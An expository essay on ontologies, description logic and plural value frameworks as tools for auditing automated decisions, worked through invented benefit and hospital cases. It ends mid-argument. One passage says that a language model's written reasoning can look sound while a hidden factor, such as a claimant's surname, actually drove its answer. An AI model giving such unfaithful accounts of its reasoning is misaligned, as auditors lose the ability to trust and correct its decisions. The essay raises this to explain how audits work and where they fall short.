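# Shared ontologies and plural value frameworks for auditing machine reasoning

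## Ontologies, value frameworks and audits of reasoning

In computing, an ontology is an explicit, often machine-readable specification of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations and rules that hold among them. A hospital's ontology might contain patients, diseases and drugs, a relation linking each patient to the drugs they take, and a rule that nobody can be an inpatient and an outpatient at once. Engineers built ontologies mainly so that programs written by different teams could exchange data without misreading it. Some researchers now also use them to inspect machine reasoning. Writing down the categories behind a conclusion lets people other than the system's builder check whether the conclusion follows.

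Auditing a machine's reasoning is harder when the auditors disagree about values. A benefits office, a tenants' union and a religious charity, for example, may all want to inspect the same automated decision about a family but disagree about what counts as a family. A shared list of categories could give them something specific to debate, but the choice of categories could also settle the dispute in advance in favour of whoever wrote the list.

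### What counts as an ontology

The word "ontology" comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. Computer science usually follows Gruber's *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (1993), which defines an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". For Gruber, a conceptualization consists of the objects, concepts and relations that somebody presumes to exist in an area of interest, simplified for some purpose. Whether they ultimately exist is a philosophical question, but for a knowledge-based program, what exists "is exactly that which can be represented". For example, a program that relies on a payroll ontology with no category for unpaid work cannot count such work, though the omission does not imply that none happens.

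People also use the word "ontology" for looser things, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* distinguishes several of them. A glossary lists terms with definitions in ordinary language, and only a human reader can tell whether two definitions conflict. A taxonomy arranges classes in a tree from general to specific, and the only mistake a machine can find in it is a loop, where A is a kind of B and B is a kind of A. An ontology in the fuller sense adds other relations, such as "employs" or "is part of", and axioms, which are rules from which a program can draw conclusions.

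A database schema looks similar to an ontology because it also lists kinds of records and their connections. *Ontology* (Gruber, 2009) distinguishes the two by level of description. A schema describes how a system organises its data, including details such as the key numbers that identify rows but represent nothing in the world. An ontology describes the domain itself, so engineers can use one ontology to connect several databases with different schemas.

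### Classes, relations, individuals and axioms

Many ontologies use a description logic, one of a family of formal languages that also underlie OWL, the standard Web Ontology Language. Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks (2012), in *A Description Logic Primer*, introduce the basics with a family. *Parent* is a class, meaning a set of things. *parentOf* is a relation between two things. *julia* is an individual. (Logicians call classes "concepts" and relations "roles".) Mother(julia) means that Julia is a mother, and parentOf(julia, john) that she is a parent of John. A few symbols build larger statements:

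| Symbol | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ⊑ | every … is a … | Mother ⊑ Parent: every mother is a parent |
| ≡ | has exactly the same members as | Mother ≡ Female ⊓ Parent: the mothers are the female parents |
| ⊓, ⊔, ¬ | and, or, not | Female ⊓ ¬Married: women who are not married |
| ⊤, ⊥ | everything, nothing | Male ⊓ Female ⊑ ⊥: nothing is both male and female |
| ∃ | at least one | ∃parentOf.Female: those who have a daughter |
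| ∀ | only | ∀parentOf.Female: those who have no children other than daughters, the childless included |

An automated reasoner is a program that computes what follows from a set of statements. Given Mother(julia) (Julia is a mother) and Mother ⊑ Parent (every mother is a parent), it derives that Julia is a parent, though nobody entered that fact. Baader, Horrocks and colleagues list the common tasks of a reasoner in *An Introduction to Description Logic*: testing whether a class could have any members, whether all the statements are consistent together, and whether one class is more specific than another, and answering queries.

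A model of an ontology is an arrangement of things in which all its axioms hold, and a statement follows from the ontology if it is true in every model. A reasoner therefore treats whatever nobody has stated as unknown rather than false, which logicians call the open-world assumption. This also makes an axiom behave differently from a database constraint. Suppose all sons must be male, and John is recorded as Julia's son but his sex is not recorded. A database that enforces the rule as a constraint reports an error, while a reasoner that has the rule as an axiom concludes that John is male. Krötzsch and colleagues call confusing axioms with constraints a very common source of modelling errors. This matters to an auditor because a reasoner fills a gap that a database would have flagged.

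Contradictions are worse, because an inconsistent ontology has no models and every statement is therefore vacuously true in all of them. Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks conclude in *Description Logics* that such an ontology entails every axiom.

### One lodger, two households

Suppose a benefit is open to households with an income of at most 1,500 a month. Maria applies. She earns 1,200 a month. Tom, who rents her spare room, earns 900 and does not share it with her. The example ignores his rent. Let *Resident* be the class of people living at Maria's address, *Pooler* the class of people whose income goes into the budget she lives on, and *Member* the class of people in her household. Everyone agrees that both are residents and that only Maria is a pooler. Whether her household qualifies depends on how the ontology defines *Member*.

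| Step | Household as address | Household as shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Member ≡ Resident | Member ≡ Pooler |
| Fact about Tom | Resident(tom) | ¬Pooler(tom) |
| What follows | Member(tom) | ¬Member(tom) |
| Income counted | 1,200 + 900 = 2,100 | 1,200 |
| Limit of 1,500 | claim fails | claim succeeds |

Both derivations are valid, start from the same facts and get the sums right, so the outcome depends on which definition is used. An auditor who asked only whether each conclusion followed would pass both.

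According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few ontologies use a logic that can handle arithmetic. Typically, then, the reasoner would work out who belongs to the household and an ordinary program would add up the wages. Because of the open-world assumption, the right-hand column needs an explicit statement that Tom does not pool his income. If the file had no information about his finances, the reasoner could not exclude him, and someone would have to ask. The office also cannot keep both definitions by loading them into one ontology. Together they make *Resident* and *Pooler* the same class, so Tom would be both a pooler and not a pooler, and any statement could be derived from that contradiction.

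The example is invented, but real censuses have faced the same difficulty. *Counting the Population or Describing Society* (Coast, Fanghanel and colleagues, 2016) traces how censuses defined the household over half a century. Under a 1959 United Nations text, household members could pool their incomes but did not have to, and boarders counted as members but lodgers did not. In England and Wales, the 1971 census treated a lodger who took no meals with the main household as a separate one-person household, even if he shared its kitchen and bathroom. Sharing one meal a day, even breakfast, made him a boarder and a member of the household. From 1981 a shared living room could replace the shared meal, and by 2011 the definition no longer mentioned meals and was based on shared cooking facilities and a shared living or dining space. If Tom cooks for himself in Maria's kitchen and watches television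 in her living room, he is a separate household in 1971 and part of hers in 2011, even though neither has changed how they live. Coast and colleagues interpret such revisions as reflecting changing social norms and living arrangements.

The explicit definition helps an auditor because she can point to the line that decided the claim, ask who chose it, replace it with another and run the case again. If a programmer had hidden the same choice in the code that adds up wages, the office would see only a total of 2,100.

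Yet the written definition also favours one view of family life. Defining a household by its address makes people who live together responsible for each other's upkeep, which suits a couple with a joint account and penalises Maria. Defining it by a shared budget favours a different view. A couple who keep separate accounts can claim as if they were strangers, while a brother abroad counts as a member if his wages go into the family budget. Under either definition, a claimant with a different view of family has to contest something called "household income", which looks like a neutral measurement.

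*What Is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) makes this point more generally. It argues that any representation leaves out most of the world, so a program that reasons broadly enough will reach false conclusions however careful its logic: "Sound reasoning cannot save us." Valid inference only rules out the inference itself as the source of an error. Maria's case differs slightly, since neither definition is plainly false, but there too an audit has to examine the premises as well as the inferences.

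### What a definition commits its users to

When Maria's office picked a definition, it made an ontological commitment, which is what a representation obliges its users to accept about what exists and how it is divided up. Davis and his co-authors compared such commitments to a strong pair of glasses, which sharpen one part of the world and blur another. They showed how commitments accumulate in INTERNIST, an early program for medical diagnosis. Its builders first chose to think in terms of typical cases, then organised diseases by organ system, and then had to decide which conditions to enter as diseases. The article's examples for that last choice were alcoholism, homosexuality and chronic fatigue syndrome, and doctors were also arguing over such cases outside computing.

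Gruber treated commitment to a common ontology as an agreement. A program commits if its inputs and outputs are logically consistent with the ontology's definitions, regardless of how it works internally, though strictly speaking the programmers make the commitment. The agreement does not guarantee that a program can answer every question put in the shared vocabulary. Gruber also noted that common ontologies do not address how groups of people reach consensus on a conceptualization.

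*Formal Ontology and Information Systems* (Guarino, 1998) gives a stricter account. It starts with a set *D* of things, here the people in the office's files, and a set *W* of possible worlds, here all the ways those people might live and share money. A conceptual relation is a function ρ: *W* → 2^(*D*ⁿ). For each world, it returns the groups of *n* things that stand in the relation there; "same household as" has *n* = 2, so it returns a set of pairs. A conceptualization is the triple *C* = ⟨*D*, *W*, ℜ⟩, where ℜ is a set of such relations. An ontological commitment is the pair *K* = ⟨*C*, ℑ⟩, where ℑ ties each word of the vocabulary to a thing in *D* or a relation in ℜ. The axioms of an ontology only approximate this commitment, because they exclude some absurd readings of the words but do not fix their meaning.

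Possible worlds matter because two definitions can agree on every actual case and still differ. If two offices have only couples with joint accounts as claimants, and one defines households by address and the other by budget, their files will agree perfectly. The difference appears only in a world with a lodger, who shares the address but not the budget. An auditor who wants to know how a system defines "household" therefore has to test cases that are not in the files.

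A neutral test for identifying any theory's commitments would help. Philosophers have looked for one, for instance by first translating the theory into formal logic. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment*, people with different views of what exists also disagree about the translation.

Guarino concluded that combining local ontologies may produce agreement in name only, because two systems can use the same words, and even have overlapping ontologies, when the situations their builders had in mind do not overlap at all. He suggested agreeing on the most general categories first. An ontology of these categories, such as object and process, is called an upper (or top-level, or foundational) ontology and is meant to sit above the ontologies of particular domains. Two well-known ones are Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), by the philosopher Barry Smith and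 collaborators, and DOLCE. The international standard ISO/IEC 21838 sets out requirements for upper ontologies, and later parts describe BFO and DOLCE as meeting them.

The DOLCE ontology has four basic categories (Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues, *DOLCE*, 2023). Endurants, such as a table or a person, are wholly present whenever they exist and can change over time. Perdurants, such as a tennis match, unfold in time, so only part of them is present at any moment. Qualities are features that belong to one bearer, like the particular red of a particular rose. Abstracts, such as sets, have no place in space or time. DOLCE also separates a statue from the matter that constitutes it, because the matter existed earlier and can outlast the statue. Borgo and colleagues present all this as a commonsense view, shaped by language, human cognition and social practice, but it is disputed whether even categories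 this general can be neutral. The categories settle little in Maria's case. She and Tom are endurants and his stay in the spare room is a perdurant, but the benefits ontology still has to define *Member*.

### Values, moral theories and the thing inspected

Once the auditors have found the definition, they can use a value framework to judge it. A value framework is a structured set of values used to describe or judge choices. Schwartz's basic values and the moral foundations are two that psychologists use. An auditor might record under fairness that the office counted wages Maria cannot spend, and under security that the address rule spares claimants an inquiry into their bank accounts. A list of values does not by itself determine which consideration should take priority.

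A moral theory goes further, as a general account of what makes actions right or wrong. A utilitarian, who judges by total welfare, would compare how all claimants and taxpayers fare under each definition, counting the cost of checking. A Kantian deontologist, who judges by duties and respect for persons, might object that the address rule assigns Tom a duty of support he never took on. People who hold different moral theories can still agree that the rule counted Tom's 900.

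An audit is an inspection of a system's reasoning or conduct against stated questions or criteria, with findings that others can check. An auditor may ask both "Did the system count Tom's income?" and "Was it right to count it?", but the two questions need different evidence. The evidence available also depends on what the auditor can examine.

A rule-based system gives her a symbolic derivation, which is the chain of facts and axioms in the table. If the log is accurate, those steps produced the result, and she can check each one mechanically.

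If the office uses a language model instead, she may have a reasoning trace, the text of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. For example, the model might write that Tom lives at the address, so his wages count and the claim fails. She can match those sentences to classes and axioms and test the argument as written. But the text can be a sound argument without being the cause of the answer. Maria's surname might have led the model to refuse the claim, even though the stated reason was Tom's wages. Checking the trace's logic cannot rule this out. The problem does not arise with a symbolic derivation, because the steps in it are the ones that produced the answer.

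Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity, the numbers its network computes while it processes the text. They look for patterns that track a concept and alter them to see whether the answer changes. This can provide evidence about what caused the answer, which a trace cannot. But the patterns are not labeled, so before anyone can report that the model represented Tom as part of the household, a researcher has to decide what would count as a representation of a household. That requires choosing again whether to define a household by address or by budget.

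## Whether people who disagree about values can share categories

Two auditors who define a household differently can still agree that a lodger lives at a certain address and earns 900 a month. The philosophical case for shared categories builds on agreement of this kind. It has four premises:

1. People can locate a disagreement only if they identify the same thing and ask the same question about it.
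2. People with different values still agree on many descriptions.
3. They can state those descriptions in common categories.
4. Any of them can check reasoning that uses those categories.

If all four are true, people who disagree about values can still inspect a piece of reasoning together, but only the parts they can agree on how to describe. Most of the support comes from work on constitutions, courts and a natural history museum, so it needs some adjusting before it applies to an audit.

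An invented case can help test the premises. A hospital program ranks patients waiting for hip replacements. It moves a woman of 78 from fourth place to ninth because its rule favours patients who will probably use the new joint longest. The three auditors of this decision are an economist who judges by total benefit, a patients' advocate who wants everyone to wait equally long, and a chaplain who would put the patient in most pain first.

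### Identifying the same thing

If the economist defends the program's rule and the advocate objects to what happened to this woman, they may not disagree, since a good rule can have a bad result in a particular case. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gives a simpler example. Someone who says that a picture is in tempera, not oils, assumes that both speakers mean the same thing by "painted in oils", so they can settle the question by examining the paint. People who argue over whether the picture is a work of art often can't settle it that way, because they disagree about the proper use of the term.

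People who disagree about a question must also mean the same thing by its words. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, imagine two people who disagree about what makes a distribution just, one favouring equality and the other proportion to merit. The two seem to disagree about whether a single concept applies to a particular distribution, which they could not do if each meant something different by "just". Elstein and Hurka therefore prefer an account on which both use the same concept.

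The first premise therefore seems sound. It is also a limited claim, because people can share an object and a question while describing the object in very different ways.

### Agreement from different starting points

The political philosopher John Rawls asked how a democracy can stay stable when its citizens hold irreconcilable religious, philosophical and moral views. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) treats such diversity as permanent, since only oppressive state power could keep everyone to a single doctrine. His later essay *Public Reason Revisited* calls this diversity reasonable pluralism, because many of the conflicting doctrines are reasonable.

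Rawls's answer is an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles of political justice for different reasons. In his example, one group supports basic liberties because its faith teaches toleration, another because it follows a liberal moral philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and another because the political values seem sufficient in themselves. Rawls wants the principles to give citizens a shared point of view for examining together whether their institutions are just, which is close to what the hospital's auditors need.

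He also distinguishes such a consensus from a truce. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century might have accepted toleration while neither could win, but each believed that rulers should suppress heresy and would have dropped toleration once in power. A shared vocabulary for audits could be a similar truce if the parties accept it only until one of them can impose its own.

Rawls concedes that an overlapping consensus is not always possible. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* goes further and argues that free reasoning also leads people to disagree about most political questions, leaving only a narrow, thin and highly abstract consensus. The hospital's auditors need less agreement than Rawls's citizens, because they only have to agree on what the program did, not on what justice requires. But the objection still applies to any list of categories that people agree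 on because it is vague.

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls an agreement incompletely theorised when people accept a particular conclusion without settling the general theory behind it. For example, people can support the same law to protect endangered species, some out of duty to nature, others for ecological stability, and others because an obscure species might yield a medicine.

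Incompletely theorised agreements occur at several levels. People may agree on a general principle but disagree about cases, as when people who all condemn murder disagree about abortion. They may agree on a more specific rule, such as that a government may restrict speech only if there is a clear and present danger, but disagree about why the rule is right and whether it covers a particular speech by the Ku Klux Klan. Or they may agree on who should win a case and on a modest reason for it. Sunstein is most interested in this last kind, because judges have to decide cases quickly whether or not they share a philosophy.

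One of his examples is the United States Sentencing Commission. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness, and they had no data linking small changes in punishment to deterrence, so they based their guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences. The term "disability" in social security law is an example closer to a shared ontology. People can accept a rule that defines it and apply that rule to a claimant without any theory of which disabled people deserve support.

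This suggests that an audit should look for categories that its auditors can all apply to a particular case. All three hospital auditors would accept "fairness" as a heading, but that resembles the agreement that murder is wrong. "Expected years of use" is more like "disability", since they can all apply it to the woman's file. Sunstein (2007) writes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" help people to write a constitution, and agreements on particular practices help them to live under it.

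But agreement does not make a rule good. Sunstein notes that everyone could understand a law against working before age twenty, yet it would be neither just nor efficient. The Sentencing Commission's averages may have preserved the ignorance or prejudice of earlier judges. Auditors who adopt a category because nobody objects to it run the same risk.

### How far disagreements follow values

Rawls and Sunstein offer arguments and examples, not measurements. If disagreements closely followed differences in values, people with different values might have little left to share. *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues, 2023) looked for this pattern on Reddit. The researchers collected 11.4 million comments from about 19,000 users and trained a language model to detect which of Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security or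 stimulation, each comment involved. They counted these values to build a profile of each user, then compared the profiles of pairs of users whose posts human annotators had labelled as agreeing or disagreeing.

They ran 100 tests, varying the forum, the measure of similarity and the number of value-related posts they required from each user. For each test they calculated a Bayes factor, which here is the probability of the data if disagreeing pairs have less similar values, divided by the probability of the data if both kinds of pair are equally similar. They treated factors between a third and three as undecided. Most tests favoured no difference. Six favoured a difference, five of them in the Black Lives Matter forum, and the strongest had a Bayes factor of about 17. Because the tests reused the same data, those five are weaker evidence than five separate findings would be.

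The method could have missed a real link because it infers what people care about from how often they mention it. In another experiment, 26 people completed a standard questionnaire about their values and gave 572 judgments on 22 Reddit posts. Most of the results were inconclusive and two favoured a link. When van der Meer and colleagues read individual exchanges, they found some disagreements with no apparent reasoning about values, and others in which a user objected to only part of a post.

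This supports the second premise only indirectly, since nobody measured whether the users agreed on descriptions. It does give auditors a reason not to assume that a given dispute between the economist and the chaplain comes from their different values. They may have read different parts of the file.

### Cooperation without consensus at a museum

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines how people with different aims worked together at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley in its first decades. Joseph Grinnell, the first director, wanted data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Annie Alexander founded and financed the museum to record Californian wildlife before it vanished. Amateur collectors loved the expeditions and wanted recognition for their conservation work. Most trappers wanted money, and Alexander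 complained that it was nearly impossible to stop them from breaking the animals' skulls.

Star and Griesemer explain their cooperation partly by what they call boundary objects. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but robust enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. They found four types at the museum:

| Type | Example | How it helped |
|---|---|---|
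| Repository | the indexed collection of specimens | each group could take what it needed without negotiating over purposes |
| Ideal type | the idea of a species | it matched no single animal exactly but was good enough for communication |
| Coincident boundaries | maps of California | amateurs filled the state's outline with trails and campsites, biologists with ecological zones |
| Standardised form | the collector's record of a captured animal | dispersed collectors sent back comparable information |

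The maps illustrate how little the first premise requires, since everyone could refer to California without agreeing on what was important inside its borders. The forms support the third premise, that people can state their descriptions in common categories. Collectors who knew no evolutionary theory could record where and when they had caught an animal, because Grinnell standardised the method of recording without trying to standardise beliefs about evolution. Star and Griesemer conclude that people can cooperate without consensus.

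The museum is weaker evidence for the premise that any party can check the reasoning. Collectors supplied the records, but biologists drew the conclusions, and Alexander took little interest in the theory. Grinnell also designed the procedures around the questions he wanted to answer. Star and Griesemer acknowledge a managerial bias in their account, which covers the director and the patron much more fully than the collectors. An auditor in the position of a Berkeley collector could fill in a form but could not challenge the conclusions the director drew from it.

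Rawls adds that agreement on principles is "worthless" unless people also agree on how to assess whether those principles are satisfied, and he recommends using common sense and the uncontroversial parts of science. At the hospital, a computer can verify that the program applied its rule correctly to the figures it had, but the auditors still need an agreed way to estimate how long the woman would use a new hip. If they trust different medical studies, sharing the category "expected years of use" will let them see exactly where they differ, but it won't settle who is right.

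### Words that describe and judge at once

People with different values can easily share descriptions such as age and place on a waiting list. It is harder to say whether moving the woman down the list was cruel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thin concepts such as "bad", which evaluate but describe very little, with thick concepts such as "cruel" and "selfish", which both evaluate and describe. An act can be bad in many ways, but it is selfish only if the agent gives herself some priority over others.

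The philosopher John McDowell argued that the description in a thick concept cannot be separated from the judgment, which is a problem for an ontology that puts the description in a shared category and leaves the judgment to each auditor. If "cruel" were a neutral description plus a condemnation, someone could learn from the description alone which acts people call cruel, without understanding why they condemn them. But McDowell held that an outsider with no grasp of their concern could not predict how they would apply the word to new cases.

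Elstein and Hurka accept that the outsider would fail and deny that this makes the parts inseparable. McDowell assumed, they argue, that the descriptive part would have to identify every case by itself, when it might only narrow the field. Their analysis of "distributively just" runs roughly as follows:

"*x* is distributively just" means that *x* is a good distribution and that its shape has some properties that make any distribution with them good.

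The descriptive part of the meaning of "just" rules out some uses, such as calling a distribution just merely because generous people brought it about. But it does not specify which properties of a distribution make it good, so an egalitarian can say equality and someone else can say proportion to merit. Although the descriptive and evaluative parts are separate, an outsider who knows only the description cannot apply the word, because finding out which distributions are just requires judging which properties make them good.

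McDowell and his critics agree that nobody can tick a box marked "cruel" from neutral facts alone, and for an audit this agreement matters more than their dispute. Elstein and Hurka's analysis suggests a better form, on which each auditor names the feature she thinks makes the decision cruel. The others can then check whether the decision has that feature. McDowell's argument also allows an outsider to try to understand a community's concerns without sharing them. The economist could learn what the chaplain would call cruel and record it as the chaplain's judgment without endorsing it.

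Some thick words raise a different problem, because people who reject the values behind them refuse to use them. Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect must accept that it is rude. Her critics offer "lewd" as a counterexample. By the same reasoning, anyone who recognises an overt sexual display would have to condemn it as lewd, but many people see nothing inconsistent in declining to. Foot's defenders can answer that a word may apply even when someone refuses to use it, just as a dried plum is still a prune if someone won't call it one. An atheist auditing a content filter faces a similar problem with the category "blasphemous". She can check whether the filter followed the category's definition, but may object to signing a report that classifies a novel as blasphemous.

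Replacing every thick word in an audit with a long list of neutral properties might make the audit easier to verify but harder for most people to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* reports the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's claim that even toddlers can know what it takes to follow a rule such as "Be kind to your brother".

### Words whose proper use is in dispute

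Gallie thought that some arguments over words are endless but not confused. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the champions are the team that plays best. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, and others in height, swerve or spin, and each team's supporters call it the champions. The teams are all playing the same game, because every bowler needs some of each quality, but they rank those qualities differently.

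He called such concepts essentially contested and gave seven conditions for them. The concept must describe something as a valued achievement. That achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and it must be able to change unpredictably as circumstances do. Each party must know that others contest its use of the concept and understand something of their criteria. All of them must trace the concept back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, such as an admired early team. Finally, it must be plausible that their competition sustains or improves the achievement. The last two conditions distinguish an essentially contested concept from a confusion in which people use one word for unrelated things.

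Democracy is one of Gallie's examples. Some people understand it mainly as the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, some as equal access to political office, and others as continuous participation by citizens. Gallie admitted that none of his real examples fits his conditions perfectly, but if democracy fits them even roughly, an ontology with only one definition of it takes a side in the dispute. His requirement that each party appreciate the others' criteria is more encouraging for an audit, because people who understand why their opponents use a word differently can inspect a decision by those criteria too.

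### Fairness and harm on an audit form

"Fairness" comes close to both descriptions. It evaluates and describes at once, and Gallie found two opposed uses of the related phrase "social justice", one about rewarding merit and the other about assuring a worthwhile life to everyone who cooperates. At the hospital, the advocate may call the woman's new place on the list unfair because she will wait longer than others, while the chaplain may call it unfair because she is in more pain. If the only question on the form were "Was it fair?", both would answer "no", and their disagreement about what the hospital should do next would be hidden. It would be better to ask each auditor which pattern they mean, such as equal waits or priority by pain, and whether the list follows it.

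Even this form has to define what counts as a view about fairness. Elstein and Hurka consider a utilitarian who says that the just distribution is whichever one produces the most happiness. They see no settled truth about whether this is a view of distributive justice or a proposal to do without it. Similarly, the economist's opinion is recorded as a rival account of fairness if the hospital's form accepts "largest total benefit" as a pattern of fairness, and as a reason to override fairness if it does not.

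"Harm" does not meet Gallie's first condition, since it is hardly a valued achievement, and the auditors may agree on most of the facts behind it. The woman will have five more months of pain, but whether the program harmed her depends on what her situation is compared with. She is worse off than if she had kept fourth place, and better off than if she had no operation at all. Some people also reserve "harm" for wrongful injury, so they would first want to know whether the rule was justified. If the auditors are asked only whether there was harm, they could answer different questions, which is the failure described in the first premise.

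Separate entries for "added months of pain" and "compared with what" would avoid most of this. But the chaplain may say that letting others overtake the woman in the queue because of her age also injured her dignity. The form would omit the chaplain's main complaint if it left out dignity, but including it would bring back a thick concept. People are therefore most likely to agree on descriptions and state them in common categories when they are describing things like months and places in a queue. For words like "fair" and "harmful", auditors can share a record of the competing criteria more easily than a single entry.

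### Several values and one score

None of this implies that the three auditors are equally right. Relativists hold that a value judgment is true only relative to a culture or a person. Value pluralists hold that there are several genuine values that can't be reduced to one. Relief of pain and equal treatment, for example, may both be valuable and still conflict at the hospital. A pluralist may also believe that gratuitous cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. Rawls's pluralism instead concerns the variety of doctrines that citizens actually hold. He denied that setting their disputes aside showed scepticism about moral truth, and compared it to religious toleration, which does not require anyone to doubt their faith.

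Isaiah Berlin is the philosopher most closely associated with value pluralism. Rawls describes one of Berlin's suggestions as balancing competing values directly against each other and adjusting them until the overall pattern seems best. This requires judgment but no unit of measurement. Values are incommensurable when they have no common unit. Rawls used the term for the political fact that citizens have no agreed way to measure their conceptions of a good life against one another. Sunstein applies it to the values themselves and claims that nobody can rank human goods on one scale "without doing violence to those very goods".

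A single audit score needs such a scale. Suppose the auditors somehow agree to give the hospital's present rule 8 out of 10 for benefit and 4 for fairness, and an alternative rule 5 for benefit and 8 for fairness. Let *w* be the weight of fairness and 1 − *w* the weight of benefit. The totals are:

present rule: 8(1 − *w*) + 4*w* = 8 − 4*w*

alternative: 5(1 − *w*) + 8*w* = 5 + 3*w*

The alternative wins when *w*, the weight on fairness, is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. With equal weights it wins 6.5 to 6, and with a weight of 0.4 on fairness it loses 6.2 to 6.4. A hospital that published only the totals would present a choice of weight as if it were a measurement. The weight also sets an exchange rate between fairness and benefit, and if the two values have no common unit, no rate is correct. At equal weights, for example, one point of fairness makes up for one lost point of benefit.

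Incommensurable options may still be comparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that people can often judge one option better overall without a unit for the difference. She also argues that two comparable options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Suppose the chaplain thinks that neither hospital rule is better overall. If the rules were exactly equal, any small improvement to the present one, such as one day less waiting for everyone, would make it better than the other. The chaplain may reasonably think that it would not. A score cannot represent that judgment, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

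Auditors can avoid the exchange rate by reporting each value separately. They can then rank two rules only when one is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. A rule that scored 8 for benefit and 8 for fairness would beat both of the others at any weight strictly between 0 and 1. But the auditors would first have to agree on the fairness score, which the advocate bases on equal waits and the chaplain bases on pain.

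## How an ontology is used to inspect a machine's reasoning

Maria's claim depended on one definition and a handful of facts. A working ontology may contain thousands of axioms, so auditors must find the one that decided a case before they can dispute it. Other systems contain no axioms, so auditors have only a text or a network's numbers to examine. Researchers have therefore developed techniques that apply an ontology to the derivation of a rule-based system, the sentences a language model writes, a black box's responses to inputs, or the activity inside a network.

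### Finding the axioms behind a conclusion

A justification for a conclusion is a set of axioms that entails it, but would not if any one axiom were removed. In symbols, *J* is a justification for a conclusion *c* in an ontology *O* if *J* ⊆ *O*, *J* ⊨ *c* (read "*J* entails *c*"), and no proper subset of *J* entails *c*.

Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, give a university ontology that is small enough to work through by hand:

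1. Every researcher is a person with a PhD title.
2. Every professor is a researcher with a tenured position.
3. Bob is a researcher.
4. Mike is a professor.
5. Bob and Mike collaborate.
6. Mike supervises Bob.

Suppose a reasoner concludes from an ontology that Mike has a PhD. To find out why, a program can remove one statement at a time and rerun the reasoner. The conclusion still follows after the program removes statements 3, 5 and 6, so it leaves them out. Removing 1, 2 or 4 breaks the conclusion, so the program puts each of those back, and these three statements are the justification.

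Suppose Mike is a concert pianist who became a professor without a doctorate. One critic may say that a pianist is not a researcher and reject statement 2. Another may say that artistic work is research and reject statement 1. Both agree that the conclusion is wrong, and each can use the justification to identify the axiom they reject.

A conclusion can have several justifications. If the university adds a seventh statement, that anyone who supervises a researcher has a PhD title, then 3, 6 and 7 also entail that Mike has one. Rejecting statement 1 is then no longer enough, because a critic has to reject at least one statement from each set, which gives nine possible pairs. To find the second set, the program removes a member of the first and searches again. In the worst case, the number of justifications grows exponentially with the size of the ontology. If a tool displays only a few of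 them, a critic may think she has refuted a conclusion that still follows from another set.

The hospital's auditors could use a complete set of justifications to learn what the ranking program ignored. If the woman's pain appears in none of them, it played no part in deriving her place on the list. But the chaplain would have to think to look for it, because a justification contains only what someone entered. A conclusion that the program failed to reach has no justification. To investigate one, an auditor needs abduction, which searches for statements that would produce the missing conclusion if added.

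### Checking what a language model writes

To check a language model's answer against an ontology, someone has to translate its sentences into statements about classes, relations and individuals, because the answer has no axioms to trace. A reasoner can then check for contradictions, and a constraint checker can find records that break rules about the data, such as one requiring every applicant's file to state an income. SHACL is the web standard for writing such rules.

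*Automated Validation of Textual Constraints Against AutomationML via LLMs and SHACL* (2025) applies the idea to engineering models. A language model translates written requirements into SHACL constraints, a checker tests an ontology built from the engineering file against them, and a language model explains the results in ordinary language. The checking is mechanical, but a model can make mistakes in both the translation and the explanation. *NL2SHACL-Bench* (2026) tests only the translation. It gives models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a description, the relevant piece of an ontology and one worked example, then scores the constraints they write.

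Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, propose checking the answers of business software in this way. Their 1,800-run experiment tested whether models answer better when the prompt contains the ontology, and did not test the checking itself. They wrote 50 tasks about financial technology, insurance, health care, and Vietnamese banking and insurance. Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B each did every task three times under each of four conditions. In the first three conditions, the prompt contained no background material, plain paragraphs taken from the ontology's source documents, or the structured ontology. The fourth used the structured ontology and added a quality judge that flagged weak answers without changing them. Claude Sonnet 4 graded all the answers.

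Claude's average score rose from 0.58 with no background to 0.77 with the ontology and 0.83 with the plain paragraphs. The ontology and the paragraphs did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. The ontology helped most with the two Vietnamese industries, raising scores by 0.28 and 0.29, compared with an average of 0.12 for the other three industries. Tuan and Sanyal think this is because the models' training data contained less about the Vietnamese industries. On some familiar topics, the ontology made the answers worse. For example, the score on a question about an insurer's "combined ratio" fell from 0.81 to 0.50.

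These scores measure agreement with the ontology, which can differ from correctness. The answer key came from the same ontology that was used in the prompts, so a model could lose marks for a defensible answer based on a different definition. An auditor who rejects the ontology's definitions learns little from the improvement.

The proposed check counts an answer *a* as valid if and only if the ontology *O* does not entail its negation (*O* ⊭ ¬*a*). For example, if an office defines a household by a shared budget and has recorded that Tom does not share Maria's, the check would reject a model's answer that he belongs to her household. But Tuan and Sanyal warn that translating free text into the language of an ontology is error-prone, and a traffic rule shows how much the check depends on that translation.

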